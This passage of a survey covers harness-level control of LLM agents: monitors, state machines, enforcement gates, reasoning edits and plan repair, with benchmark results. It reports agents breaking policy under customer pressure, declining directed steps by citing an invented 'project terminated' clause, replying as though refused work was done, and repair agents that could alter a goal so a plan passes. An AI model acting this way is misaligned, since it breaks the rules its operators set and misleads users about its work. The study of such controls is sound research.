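They also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 when Dafny checked the plan, and 12 when the model could also build its plan from reusable pieces. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, presumably because blocked agents could fall back on the plan. The test doesn't show how much the proof contributes once the monitor is in place. To block forbidden calls, the monitor needs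 only the rules and a record of earlier calls, so an operator can use one without a formal plan.

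## Keeping task state and rules outside the model

A monitor like Soteria's needs the rules and a record of earlier calls. The agent's prompt usually contains the same information as prose, but the model then has to find, interpret and act on it at every step. The harness can instead store and update the order of work, the record of finished steps and the list of permitted actions. To influence the agent's behavior with this information, the harness can show the agent the record, state what the record implies, or refuse actions that conflict with it.

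### Fixed workflows and state machines

In the strictest arrangement, the program decides everything except the content of each step. A fixed workflow for buying equipment might call the model to draft a request for quotes, save the draft, and later call the model again to compare the replies. Companies already run many ordinary processes on workflow engines such as Temporal and Airflow, which record a job's progress and hold back each step until the steps it depends on have finished.

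A state machine can give the agent more choice, because it may allow several moves from the same state. StateFlow (2024) is an early example for language models. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes it as a system in which a developer writes the states in advance, and the current state determines which prompt the model receives and which tools it may use. For instance, a purchasing agent waiting for quotes might have a tool for reading mail but none for placing an order.

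#### XFlow

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about the values that pass from one stage to the next. A workflow is written as a document that mixes ordinary instructions with short blocks of code, and a compiler checks that every name and stage it refers to exists. When the agent runs, anything the model writes is at first a *proposed* value. It becomes *validated* once it has the right type and an allowed source, and *committed* once it meets any further condition, such as a person's approval. If a committed value later changes, the program marks everything computed from it as out of date, which addresses one source of state drift.

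XFlow was wrapped around a plain ReAct agent and tested on τ³-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without and then with XFlow.

| Domain | Task completed | Rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% | 83.7% → 85.0% |
| Airline | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 80.4% |
| Telecom | 99.1% → 100% | 63.7% → 100% | 63.1% → 100% |

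XFlow affected whether the agent followed the rules more than how often it completed its tasks. Without XFlow, the agent completed almost every telecom task but broke a rule in over a third of its runs. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, XFlow left the share of retail runs that both succeeded and followed the rules unchanged at 63.2%. In effect, it eliminated the successes that broke a rule without turning them into rule-following ones.

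Whether a run broke a rule can be a matter of interpretation. In one airline task, a customer wanted a passenger's surname corrected, and the policy required explicit confirmation before any change. The plain agent asked only about the date of birth. The customer confirmed it and added, "Just update the name." Li, Peng and colleagues count the change that followed as a violation, though many people would take that sentence as permission. They also derived the compliance score from the policy the agent had to follow. To the extent that XFlow's protocol encodes the same reading of that policy, its design partly guarantees a high score.

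The gains on other kinds of work were small. On SWE-bench Verified, XFlow raised the success rate from 77.4% to 79.8%, or 12 more repairs out of 500.

#### DANA

The argument for giving the program more responsibility predates these results. *DANA* (Luong, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) attributes the inconsistency of agents to having a language model invent a new procedure for every problem and then interpret most of its steps. Its agent has one store of expert knowledge and another of procedures known to work. The agent first looks for a suitable procedure and writes a new one only if it finds none.

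Luong and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Aitomatic, report over 90% accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of financial-analysis questions. Two features of the test weaken this result as evidence for symbolic structure. First, the version they tested uses hierarchical task plans. They class such plans as natural-language programs when the tasks are written in natural language, and a language model still interprets each task. Second, the agent is given expert knowledge that an ordinary agent lacks, and we can't tell from one accuracy figure how much that knowledge contributed and how much the structure did.

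### The state-coupling experiment

XFlow and DANA each change many parts of an agent at once. Zhang, Kweon and Han kept the task, the model and the rules the same and varied only how strongly the task state affected the agent.

Each episode is a conversation about a procurement project. The user first sends a plan with, for example, ten steps, some of which have to wait for others. Over 44 turns, the scripted user then asks for the steps out of order and changes the plan midway, cancelling one step and dropping a prerequisite of another. As traps, the user twice asks for a step that isn't ready, twice brings up a finished step as though it were new, and once asks about the cancelled step. The user also gives one genuine order to redo a step, which the agent should obey.

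#### The state machine

The task state has four parts:

$$G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$$

$V$ is the set of steps. $E$ is the set of prerequisites, where a pair $(u,v)$ means that step $v$ needs step $u$ first. $\sigma$ gives each step a status, and $\alpha$ contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered the agent to repeat. The program works out the status of a step $v$ by taking the first line that applies:

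$$\sigma(v)=\begin{cases}\text{CANCELLED} & \text{the user has cancelled } v\\ \text{DONE} & \text{a valid receipt for } v \text{ exists}\\ \text{BLOCKED} & \text{a prerequisite of } v \text{ is unfinished}\\ \text{TODO} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the user asks for a step that is TODO or in $\alpha$, the agent should carry it out exactly once. It should name the missing prerequisites of a blocked step, decline a cancelled one, and confirm that a finished one is finished.

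Only a receipt can mark a step as done. In the main test, the agent carries out a step by writing a line such as `ref RC-4808/#W1941`. The first code identifies the step and appears only in the plan. The second is a work order number that changes with every request, so the agent can't reuse an old receipt. If the agent writes that it has sent the request for quotes but gives no valid line, the step stays open.

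A program updates the statuses, but it relies on the agent's own language model for two tasks. The model extracts the steps and prerequisites from the user's plan and revisions. In each turn, a separate model call, the *matcher*, decides which step the user means and whether the user has ordered a repeat.

#### Four ways to use the state

The *raw transcript* version gives the agent only the plan and the conversation. The *checklist* version adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message. The *directive* version instead adds one line about the step in question, such as an instruction to carry it out now or not to redo it. The *enforcement gate* version gives the same directive and also rejects any attempt to carry out a blocked or cancelled step, or to repeat a finished one without an order to do so.

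In one episode, the agent obtained the insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15 and wrote the receipt `RC-4808/#W1941`. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance. The user gave a new work order, `#W7375`, but didn't mention redoing anything. Under the plan, each step happens once, and the agent should only confirm a finished step unless the user orders a redo.

With the raw transcript, the agent booked the certificate again under the new number. With the checklist, it noted that the step was already marked as done, then booked the certificate again. With the directive, it replied that it had finished the work under `#W1941` and nothing more was needed. With the gate, it also cited the old receipt, so there was nothing for the gate to block.

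#### Results

The score is *strict episode success*, which requires the agent to handle every request in the episode correctly. The table gives results for ten-step projects, with 128 episodes in each cell. "Reasoning" means the model reasons before each reply.

| How the state reaches the agent | Qwen3-235B | Same, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
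| Raw transcript | 38% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive each turn | 84% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

One mistake fails an episode, so small differences in accuracy per turn become large differences in strict success. Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly with the raw transcript and 99.9% with the gate. Each episode has 16 scored turns, so if errors were independent, 91% accuracy per turn would give a strict success rate of only 22%. The actual rate was 38%, so the errors cluster in some episodes.

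An agent sometimes quotes the step's code while refusing a request. The main scoring counts this as carrying out the step, but the lenient scoring doesn't. Under the lenient scoring, the checklist does much better, and the gate's lead over the directive is no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-235B.

The gate's 98% score also depends little on the agent. Zhang, Kweon and Han put a trivial program behind the same gate. The program had no memory and attempted every step the user mentioned, and it scored 99%. The score measures how accurate the gate's state is, and any agent that attempts what the user asks for will do well behind the gate.

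#### Why the agent repeats finished work

To find out why accurate information had so little effect, the researchers stopped 248 raw-transcript conversations when the user brought up a finished step. They then changed one thing and sampled the next reply eight times.

| Change | Replies that repeat the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Accurate checklist in the user's message | 10% |
| Accurate checklist in the system prompt | 21% |
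| Directive not to redo the step, in the user's message | 1% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% |

When they took only the most likely reply to each unchanged conversation, the agent repeated the step in 52 cases. In 42 of those, it never mentioned that the step was finished. It checked that the step's prerequisites were complete and went ahead, without checking whether the step was still necessary. The accurate table in the file-lock experiment failed in a similar way.

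The smaller Qwen3.6-35B had a different problem. In more than half of the cases where it repeated a finished step, it correctly wrote that the step was done and then added a booking line anyway. This may be partly an artifact of the test, which counted writing a line as taking an action. When the agents had to call tools instead, the smaller model repeated finished steps in only 2% of replies.

#### The agent's own ledger

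In another version, the agent kept its own ledger of what it had done, which nobody checked, and the harness showed it the ledger each turn. Even so, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of the ten-step episodes with its own ledger and 55% with the accurate checklist. On larger, fifteen-step projects, it succeeded in 79% and 59%, respectively. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that writing down a status constrains the agent's later behavior more strongly than reading one.

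The experiment in which the researchers erased the agent's earlier reply supports this idea, but the scoring accounts for most of the ledger's lead over the checklist. Under lenient scoring, the ledger and the checklist are almost level, at 81% and 79% on the smaller projects and 80% and 77% on the larger ones. The ledger didn't prevent repeats. In 44 of the 46 repeats they examined, the agent's own list already marked the step as done.

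#### Reasoning before each reply

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of the ten-step episodes when given only the raw transcript, and no difference between neighboring rows of the table was statistically significant. On the larger projects, the raw transcript still scored clearly lower than the checklist (63% against 88%), while the directive scored 95% and the gate 93%.

Most of this improvement depended on a sentence in the plan saying that each step happens only once. With the original plan, which lacked that sentence, Qwen3-235B with reasoning succeeded in 29% of the ten-step episodes. The sentence also helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study. With reasoning and the raw transcript, DeepSeek succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without the sentence and in all 32 with it.

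The result suggests that some of the need for enforcement comes from vague instructions. Before building a gate, an operator could write the missing rule into the prompt and measure how often the agent still breaks it. Thirty-two episodes from one scripted user are too few to show that a strong model never needs a gate.

### What a gate can guarantee

A gate with correct rules and state can prevent forbidden actions, but it can't guarantee that a required action will happen. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce exactly the *safety properties*, rules that some bad event never occurs. Such a monitor can enforce "Never place the order before the budget is approved", but not "Place the order", because an agent can break that rule by doing nothing. The same is true of Soteria's rule about reading a file back.

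In the procurement episodes, most of the failures with the gate in place were steps that the agent should have completed and didn't. Qwen3-235B made 68 such omissions across ten sets of episodes. In 35 of them, the gate's state wrongly marked an available step as blocked. In 16, the agent wrote the wrong code or work order number. In the other 17, the agent declined a step that the directive had told it to carry out, and in nine of those it cited a "project terminated" clause that it had invented.

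#### Legal steps in the wrong place

The experiment's standard gate checks only whether a step is allowed, not whether the user asked for it. When the researchers rebuilt the task with tools that change files, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by completing the missing prerequisites and then the step itself. Each call was allowed at the time, so the gate let them all through. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't requested eliminated these errors and raised strict success from 88% to 96%, though with 50 episodes that increase could be due to chance.

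The renamed account is a similar case. The renaming wasn't a step in the plan, so a gate that refuses only blocked, cancelled or finished steps would have allowed it, while the stricter gate would have refused it.

#### Errors in the gate's own state

Deliberately corrupting the gate's record during fifteen-step projects lowered strict success from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 wrong entries per episode, and to 41% with about two. The agent failed in all 12 episodes where the only corruption was an unfinished step marked as done, but in none of the 16 where it was a missing prerequisite. Most of the damage came from the agent following a wrong directive, and only a little from the gate rejecting correct work.

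The corruption didn't touch the log of accepted receipts, and rebuilding the list of finished steps from that log restored the right directive or verdict at nearly all of the affected points.

The matcher is harder to protect. Zhang, Kweon and Han had another model reword the user's requests, which reduced the matcher's accuracy from 100% to about 97.6%. Strict success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with the gate, but didn't fall significantly with the raw transcript or the checklist. Nearly all the matcher's errors came from one request, "place the main equipment order", which was reworded as "the major equipment acquisition" and which the matcher assigned to a neighboring step. The agent interpreted the phrase correctly when it read the raw transcript, but with a directive it followed the wrong label. The gate was still the best of the four versions.

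A refusal can also mislead the user. The gate originally reported a refused booking to the agent on the next turn, after the agent had already replied to the user. Of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, 70 came with a reply that read as though the agent had done the work. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of 89 refusals came with such a reply, and the success rate didn't change.

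### An airline and a simulated week

The researchers wrote the procurement task themselves, and its main difficulty is keeping track of the information that the state machine records. They therefore also tested the approach on two benchmarks written by other people.

#### Airline bookings

The first was the airline section of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers and must follow a written policy. The booking system doesn't check the policy's cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify. The agent's model turned the policy into 16 rules, and a program checked each proposed change against the rules and the current database. The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B on 50 tasks, with two attempts at each.

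| Version | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| One warning, which the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The gate raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 26. But just showing the agent the relevant state and rules achieved nearly the same success rate, and the three versions with rules are too close to rank. Only the gate stopped the last few violations. With only a warning, the agent sometimes gave in to the customer. After one customer claimed that a colleague had promised a refund, the agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify but cancelled it anyway as a "goodwill gesture".

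With the same gate, Qwen3.6-35B improved only from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference well within chance. This smaller but newer model seldom attempted forbidden changes. It usually got flights, payments or passenger details wrong within changes that the policy allowed, and the 16 rules did not cover those mistakes.

The quality of the rules is a bigger worry than these results suggest. The researchers checked their rules against the benchmark's reference solutions and revised two rules. The final set blocked none of the 49 correct changes in those solutions. When the model translated the same policy again in the format used before the revision, the resulting rules would have blocked 10 of the 49. An operator without reference solutions could easily deploy the worse set.

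#### Remembering intentions

The second benchmark, PM-Bench, tests whether an agent remembers to do something at the right moment. The agent goes through a simulated week with 81 scored intentions. Some become due when an event occurs in the story, others at a set time, and a few when a hidden status changes. The agent sees the time and the hidden statuses only if it asks. Finished intentions disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them.

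Here the matcher determines whether a passage of text describes the right event, because a gate can't look up whether an intention is due. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed intentions and false alarms.

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown to the agent | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives from the matcher | 0.71 | 0.72 |
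| Gate that enforces the matcher's judgment | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that enforces only recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the record was best or tied for best with both models, and it beat the agent's own ledger. Enforcing the matcher's judgment hurt Qwen3.6-35B, whose matcher recognized only 37% of due intentions. The gate refused an average of 21.5 selections per run, and 16.8 of those selections were correct. With Qwen3-235B, the same gate refused fewer than two selections per run, because the agent mostly chose what the matcher had already flagged, even when the matcher was wrong.

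The figures average four runs of the same simulated week, so they reflect chance variation within one scenario and don't show how the methods would do in others. The reversal is still informative because its cause is obvious. In the procurement task, the program could look up whether a step was finished, but here it had to rely on another model's reading of a story.

### When enforcement pays

These results fit a simple calculation. Let $v$ be the share of runs that currently fail because of an action the gate would rightly refuse, and let $c$ be the chance that the agent completes the task after the refusal. Let $s$ be the current success rate, and let $b$ be the chance that the gate ruins a run that would have succeeded by refusing a correct action. The change in the success rate is then

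$$\Delta = v\,c - s\,b.$$

Without the gate, 24% of Qwen3-235B's airline runs contained a violation that the rules could detect, and all of those runs failed. If the gate caused no successful runs to fail, the 15-point gain implies that $c$ was about 0.15/0.24, or 63%. For Qwen3.6-35B, $v$ was at most 3.5%, so even a perfect gate and an agent that always recovered could have added at most 3.5 points, too few to detect in 200 runs.

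So a gate raises the success rate when violations are common and the program identifies them correctly. Otherwise it helps little, and it does harm if it often blocks correct actions. An operator can estimate $v$ and $b$ before deploying a gate by running its rules over old logs and counting the violations they detect and the correct actions they would have blocked.

The success rate leaves out the harm that a violation causes. Suppose one forbidden change costs as much as $H$ failed tasks, and the gate prevents an average of $n$ such changes per run. The gate is then worth having if

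$$v\,c + n\,H > s\,b.$$

For Qwen3.6-35B, $n$ is about 0.035, since its 200 runs without a gate contained seven violations. If a wrong cancellation is no worse than any other failed task, the gate hardly matters. But if it is as bad as a hundred failed tasks, preventing these violations is worth as much as avoiding 3.5 failed tasks per run, far more than the gate could lose in successful tasks. The same reasoning supports using XFlow in telecom, where it removed many violations although nearly every task already succeeded without it.

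### The cost of rigidity

So far, the plan and rules have roughly suited the task, but a program can also make an agent follow a structure that doesn't fit what the agent finds.

#### A fixed workflow against reflective agents

*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) compared a fixed workflow with two agents that could review their work and try again. The task was to list the datasets in up to 50 machine-learning papers. The workflow produced 158 records. The agent that used simple rules to judge its results produced 165, and the agent that also asked the language model for a critique produced 168.

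The agents did far more work for these extra records. The two agents' shared log had 50,189 lines, compared with 7,084 in the workflow's log. The first agent produced 29 records that the workflow didn't, but it also lacked 22 of the workflow's records. In one case, the agent found no datasets in a mathematical paper on decision processes, searched again with a wider scope, and still found none. The paper may not have used any, in which case the fixed workflow would have lost nothing by moving on.

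This is thin evidence for either side. The researchers ran each version once, using only a 7-billion-parameter model, and nobody checked which records were correct. Both agents also followed a fixed overall plan, so the comparison tests retries and reflection more than the freedom to choose what to do. The study describes a more flexible agent with twelve tools but doesn't report any runs of it.

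#### A structure that can grow

StateFlow and similar designs fix their states before a run begins. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested what happens when the task changes during a run. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is given a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The agent has to work out which objects matter, and whether the machine needs all of them or any one of them. After the machine has lit up three times, the rule changes without the agent being told.

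One version of the agent had no added structure. A second followed a graph of four states: try single objects, try combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the answer. A third had the same graph and a smaller model that checked for signs that the graph was inadequate. If a rule suddenly stopped working, the program added a state for investigating the change and notified the agent.

Agents with the fixed graph were the least accurate. When the new rule was easy to find, agents were right in 87.3% of runs without a graph, 77.3% with the fixed graph and 89.1% with the expandable one. The difference between the results without a graph and with the fixed graph could be chance. When the new rule was hard to find, accuracy was 70%, 68% and 90%, in the same order.

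In runs with the hard rule where the agent saw at least one piece of evidence after the change, the fixed graph raised accuracy from 73.3% to 93.9%. But it also led the agent to trigger the change more often, and in 28% of runs the agent then submitted its old answer before seeing any new evidence. The expandable graph reduced this to 6%, so much of its benefit came from getting the agent to keep investigating. The test doesn't separate the effect of the new state from that of the message announcing it, so a simple warning might have worked just as well.

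The graph could also grow only through four extensions that its designers wrote in advance, including one for a change of rule and one for machines that work only some of the time. The extension for these machines activated in 77% of the relevant runs, but accuracy was no better than without a graph (73.3% with the graph, 76.7% without). There was also no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered. Alderete and colleagues, who work at the company Amigo AI, tested only one family of models.

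#### Pointers and long laboratory protocols

A structure can instead fix the order of checks and leave the agent free to decide how to do the work. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes instructions for automated biology laboratories. Its state machine sends every protocol through design, verification and, if necessary, correction. A language model reviews the science, and then a program checks the code against a register of 22 instruments. The program rejects, for example, a centrifuge setting of 25,000 g when the rotor's limit is 15,000 g.

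The agent also handles large records through *symbolic pointers*. The full description of a device or reagent can exceed 10,000 tokens. The model receives only a short label and a preview, and chooses an action using the label. A program then replaces the label with the complete record, so the model never has to copy the details. This keeps each record intact, but the model can still choose the wrong label.

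The hardest test had nine protocols averaging about 60 steps and ran entirely in simulation. The table compares BioProAgent with three general agent designs that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the same tools. Reflexion writes critiques of its earlier attempts, and AutoGPT keeps splitting a goal into smaller tasks.

| Agent | Protocols completed | Parameter accuracy | Compliance with physical limits |
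|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8 of 9 | 11% | 22% |
| Reflexion | 3 of 9 | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGPT | 6 of 9 | 41% | 64% |
| BioProAgent | 9 of 9 | 72% | 95% |

BioProAgent completed only one more protocol than ReAct, but its instructions were much more accurate. It also used 82% fewer tokens than AutoGPT. In a separate code-generation test, models without an agent complied with the physical limits more often than BioProAgent (up to 99.6%, compared with 95.6%). They did so mostly by writing simple, cautious code, so a high compliance score can result from attempting very little. Their parameter accuracy was below 30%, compared with 61% for BioProAgent.

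When Liu and colleagues removed the state machine, BioProAgent's code score on the long protocols fell from 0.668 to zero. Removing the verification steps lowered it only to 0.648. The drop to zero may partly reflect how much the other components rely on the state machine, since an agent designed to work without one might not score zero. Liu and colleagues didn't report the effect of removing the pointers alone.

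In a last test, Liu and colleagues gave the agents code that deliberately violated the physical limits. BioProAgent corrected 90% of the cases, and the three general agents corrected none. They then prevented ReAct from finishing until its code passed the check, but it still corrected nothing and went into an endless loop every time. They attribute this to the huge blocks of faulty data that ReAct had to reread on each attempt. BioProAgent's program instead moved the agent into a correction state and passed it the limit that the code had broken.

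## Repairing a run that has gone wrong

BioProAgent could fix its faulty code by rewriting it, because the code hadn't run yet. Repair takes more steps once an agent has acted on a mistake. Suppose an agent is furnishing an office and the user cancels an order for desks, but the agent's notes still list the order as open. A repair has to correct that entry and recompute whatever depended on it, such as the delivery booking and the remaining budget. If the agent has already paid the supplier a deposit, somebody also has to get the money back, because correcting the agent's memory won't recover it.

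Agents seldom do all this by themselves. In the 95 failed runs, no response completely removed the wrong state, though a sample of failures would be expected to contain few successful repairs. A person or program can instead change the agent's reasoning text or a structured object, such as a status field, a plan or a workflow.

### Editing the reasoning by hand

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) displays a chain of thought as a graph with one node per step. The user can flag a step, prune it along with everything after it, or add a step of their own. The program then builds a new prompt from the steps that remain, and the model continues from that prompt. In one example, the model correctly counted 98 legs on a farm's cows and chickens, then added two for the farmer. The user pruned the last two steps in less than 15 seconds.

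With this tool, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 68% to 92% on 100 planning tasks, such as scheduling a conference. The model was the now very old Llama-2-70B. In the comparison condition, users could only accept an answer or regenerate it. The 24 participants had backgrounds in computing or related fields and could presumably have solved most grade-school math problems unaided. The study had no condition where they worked unaided or typed corrections into a chat, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the tool.

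In an ordinary chain of thought, the graph also doesn't show which steps depend on which, because it links each step only to the next. Pruning a mistake therefore removes every later step, including any that didn't depend on it. If the model had miscounted the cows, pruning that step would also have deleted its correct count of the chickens.

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares editing a model's reasoning with correcting it through chat. In chat, a model often repeats a mistake after acknowledging it. Putting the corrected steps in a new prompt doesn't always help, because the model may still continue to the same wrong ending. Zhou and colleagues therefore first run the edited text through a program that highlights the edit, removes filler and masks numbers in the earlier steps, and deletes most of what came after the edit. A second language model then condenses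 the result into a prompt. Without the program, successful corrections fell by 23%.

The main model initially answered 54.2% of 20,000 hard science and math questions correctly. One round of correction raised this to 65.2% by chat and 74.9% by editing, and four rounds raised it to 80.4% by chat and 86.7% by editing. Editing had a smaller advantage in some other comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a different set of exam questions, one round of editing beat chat by only 1.2 points. Over five rounds, editing beat the best rival interactive method by 0.7 points.

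In the large tests, an automated agent with access to the reference solutions made the edits. It corrected 150 of 200 hard problems within four rounds, while university students corrected 172, so it wasn't an unusually good editor. But a user who doesn't know the solution might edit the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may then follow the bad edit and invent a justification for it.

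A model may return to its old conclusion after a good edit, or follow a bad edit. Both possibilities are consistent with the insertion test by Okcu and colleagues, in which adding one sentence often, but not always, changed the agent's preferred move.

### Editing while the model writes

People can't watch every trace, so *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) uses a program to edit the reasoning as the model writes it. When a phrase triggers one of the program's hand-written rules, the program can replace the phrase, go back and try other continuations, or insert a required statement. The model then continues from the edited text. Unlike training on minimal edits, this leaves the model unchanged.

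They tested the method on sudden hearing loss. If the cause is in the inner ear or the hearing nerve, the patient needs steroids urgently. If something is blocking sound on its way to the inner ear (conductive hearing loss), steroids are the wrong treatment. An 8-billion-parameter medical model received 1,000 synthetic cases of each kind and was scored only on whether it recommended steroids.

| Method | Inner-ear cases right | Conductive cases right |
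|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning, with other continuations tried | 40.3% | not reported |
| Reasoning, with replacements and insertions | 33.7% | not reported |
| Reasoning, with all edits | 83.5% | 77.9% |

The improvement took an average of 17 edits per inner-ear case. In one trace, the model opened by naming "the most likely diagnosis" before looking at the test results. The program rejected that opening three times, and the model wrote nearly the same sentence each time before it produced a neutral one. In another trace, the model opened neutrally but still drew a premature conclusion later.

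The edits also spoiled some correct answers. They fixed 610 inner-ear cases and spoiled 26, and fixed 200 conductive cases and spoiled 10. The 26 are about 10% of the inner-ear cases that the model had originally got right. If $s$ is the original success rate, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the edits fix, and $b$ the share of right answers that they spoil, the new success rate is

$$s(1-b) + (1-s)\,r.$$

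For the inner-ear cases, $r$ was 0.81 and $b$ was 0.10. At these rates, editing helps only if the model was originally right less than about 89% of the time. A model that was right 95% of the time would drop to 89%. A better model would probably trigger fewer rules, which would change both rates, so an operator should measure them again before keeping the rules for a new model.

The rules also contain much of the medical knowledge. One rejects a conductive diagnosis if a tuning fork placed on the head sounds louder in the unaffected ear. In these synthetic cases, the examination findings always settle the diagnosis, so a short program that extracted them could have chosen the treatment directly. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia don't report such a baseline.

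### Auditing beliefs before acting

An agent can also check its reasoning before it acts. In *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes four versions of its reasoning in different styles and audits two of them for six kinds of fault, such as circular reasoning and missing assumptions. For each fault, it identifies the step and sets a condition the corrected step must meet. It then edits only that step and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the agent had guessed an arena's capacity at 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. It rejected the guess as unsupported during the audit, and the repaired version took the figure from a retrieved page.

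With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the audit found no fault in 24.9% of traces from plain chain of thought and 81.4% of traces from the full method. Correct answers rose from 38.3% to 43.7%. When Yuan and colleagues removed the repair step, the share of fault-free traces fell to 33.7%, but 44.0% of answers were correct. Repair evidently helped more traces pass the audit without producing more correct answers. The same audit procedure also scored the final traces, which favors a method that revises its reasoning until it passes.

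Cleaner reasoning could still matter for an agent that stores a belief and relies on it many steps later. These experiments covered only question answering and fact-checking, so they don't show whether auditing prevents bad actions.

### Changing an invalid action into a valid one

Repairs to structured objects don't depend on how a model interprets an edited sentence. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) describes Chimera, an agent that sets prices and advertising budgets for a simulated shop. GPT-4o proposes an action, and a component called the Guardian checks it against hand-written limits and replaces any value that breaks a limit with the nearest allowed one. For example, prices may rise by at most 50% in a week, so a proposed increase of 60% becomes 50%. The full system also has a statistical model that forecasts how each option would affect profit and customers' trust.

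The table gives profit over a simulated year under three different instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-4o alone | With the Guardian | Full Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance profit and trust | $1.34M | $1.69M | $1.89M |
| Favor sales volume | −$0.10M | $0.66M | $1.52M |
| Favor profit margins | $1.62M | $1.69M | $1.96M |

When told to favor volume, GPT-4o without the Guardian cut prices until the shop lost money. The Guardian prevented the loss by raising the proposed prices until they were barely profitable, but it didn't correct the belief behind them, so the agent kept proposing steep discounts.

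Full Chimera did much better in that test, but its prompt also asked for both profit and trust, while the other agents' prompts stressed only the favored goal. The test with balanced instructions is therefore a fairer comparison, and the forecasts gave a smaller advantage there.

Akarlar also used a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, to verify the Guardian. It found no violation in 174 million states, but the check covered only four price changes and six advertising budgets. A more basic limitation is that this kind of repair works only when there is a nearest valid value, as there is for a price but not for a payment to the wrong supplier.

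### Repairing a formal plan

A program can try a wider range of repairs on a formal plan, because a validator can check each result before anything runs. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, use five deterministic routines that they adapted from work by Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal. The routines need no language model and run in milliseconds. The task of archiving a locked report, whose correct plan is to unlock, move and lock it, can illustrate all five:

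| Routine | Rejected plan | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder actions | move, lock, unlock | Shift the last action to the front |
| Swap arguments | unlock, move from archive to inbox, lock | Exchange the two folders |
| Remove redundant actions | unlock, unlock, move, lock | Delete the repeated action |
| Stop at the goal | unlock, move, lock, lock | Delete the last action |
| Fill gaps | unlock, lock | Have a planner insert the missing move |

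These repairs depend on the formal problem being stated correctly. If the goal left out `(locked report)`, for example, the routine that stops at the goal would delete both `lock` actions from the fourth plan, and the validator would accept the result.

The five routines belong to a pool of 21 repair agents, most of which use a language model to rewrite the PDDL. Three hand-written rules make about a third of the choices about which agent to run next. A small model, trained on earlier runs that ended in a valid plan, makes the rest. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems, this system succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini chose the agents and 97.8% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Choosing the agents cost $0.004 per task, compared with about $0.18 for GPT-5-mini and $0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash.

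All three versions had the same 21 agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much the deterministic routines helped. Success meant only that the validator accepted the plan under the final PDDL files, which the repair agents could change. A plan could therefore pass because a repair had altered the goal.

### Revising the workflow between runs

If the same failure keeps coming back, changing the workflow may be better than fixing each run. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. The system finds the usual pattern of tool calls in logs of successfully completed tasks and turns it into a graph of model steps and tool calls. It runs this workflow on old queries and compares the calls and answers with the recorded ones. A language model then proposes changes, such as a new branch, a retry or a different prompt. A search procedure tries up to 30 versions, and the system keeps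 the one that does best on a separate set of queries.

One travel query required both the distance from Birmingham to Sacramento and hotels in Sacramento. The revised workflow looked up the distance first. A checking step then detected that the hotels were missing, and a conditional branch ran a hotel search.

The tests covered finance, sports, travel and weather, with GPT-4o-mini running the workflows. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model gave FlowScout's answers an average of 0.74 and ReAct's 0.63. FlowScout scored 0.75 for using the expected tools correctly, and ReAct scored 0.39. The tool-use comparison gave FlowScout an advantage, because it had used the old logs to improve that score and ReAct had no such logs. The measure also penalizes valid alternatives to the recorded calls.

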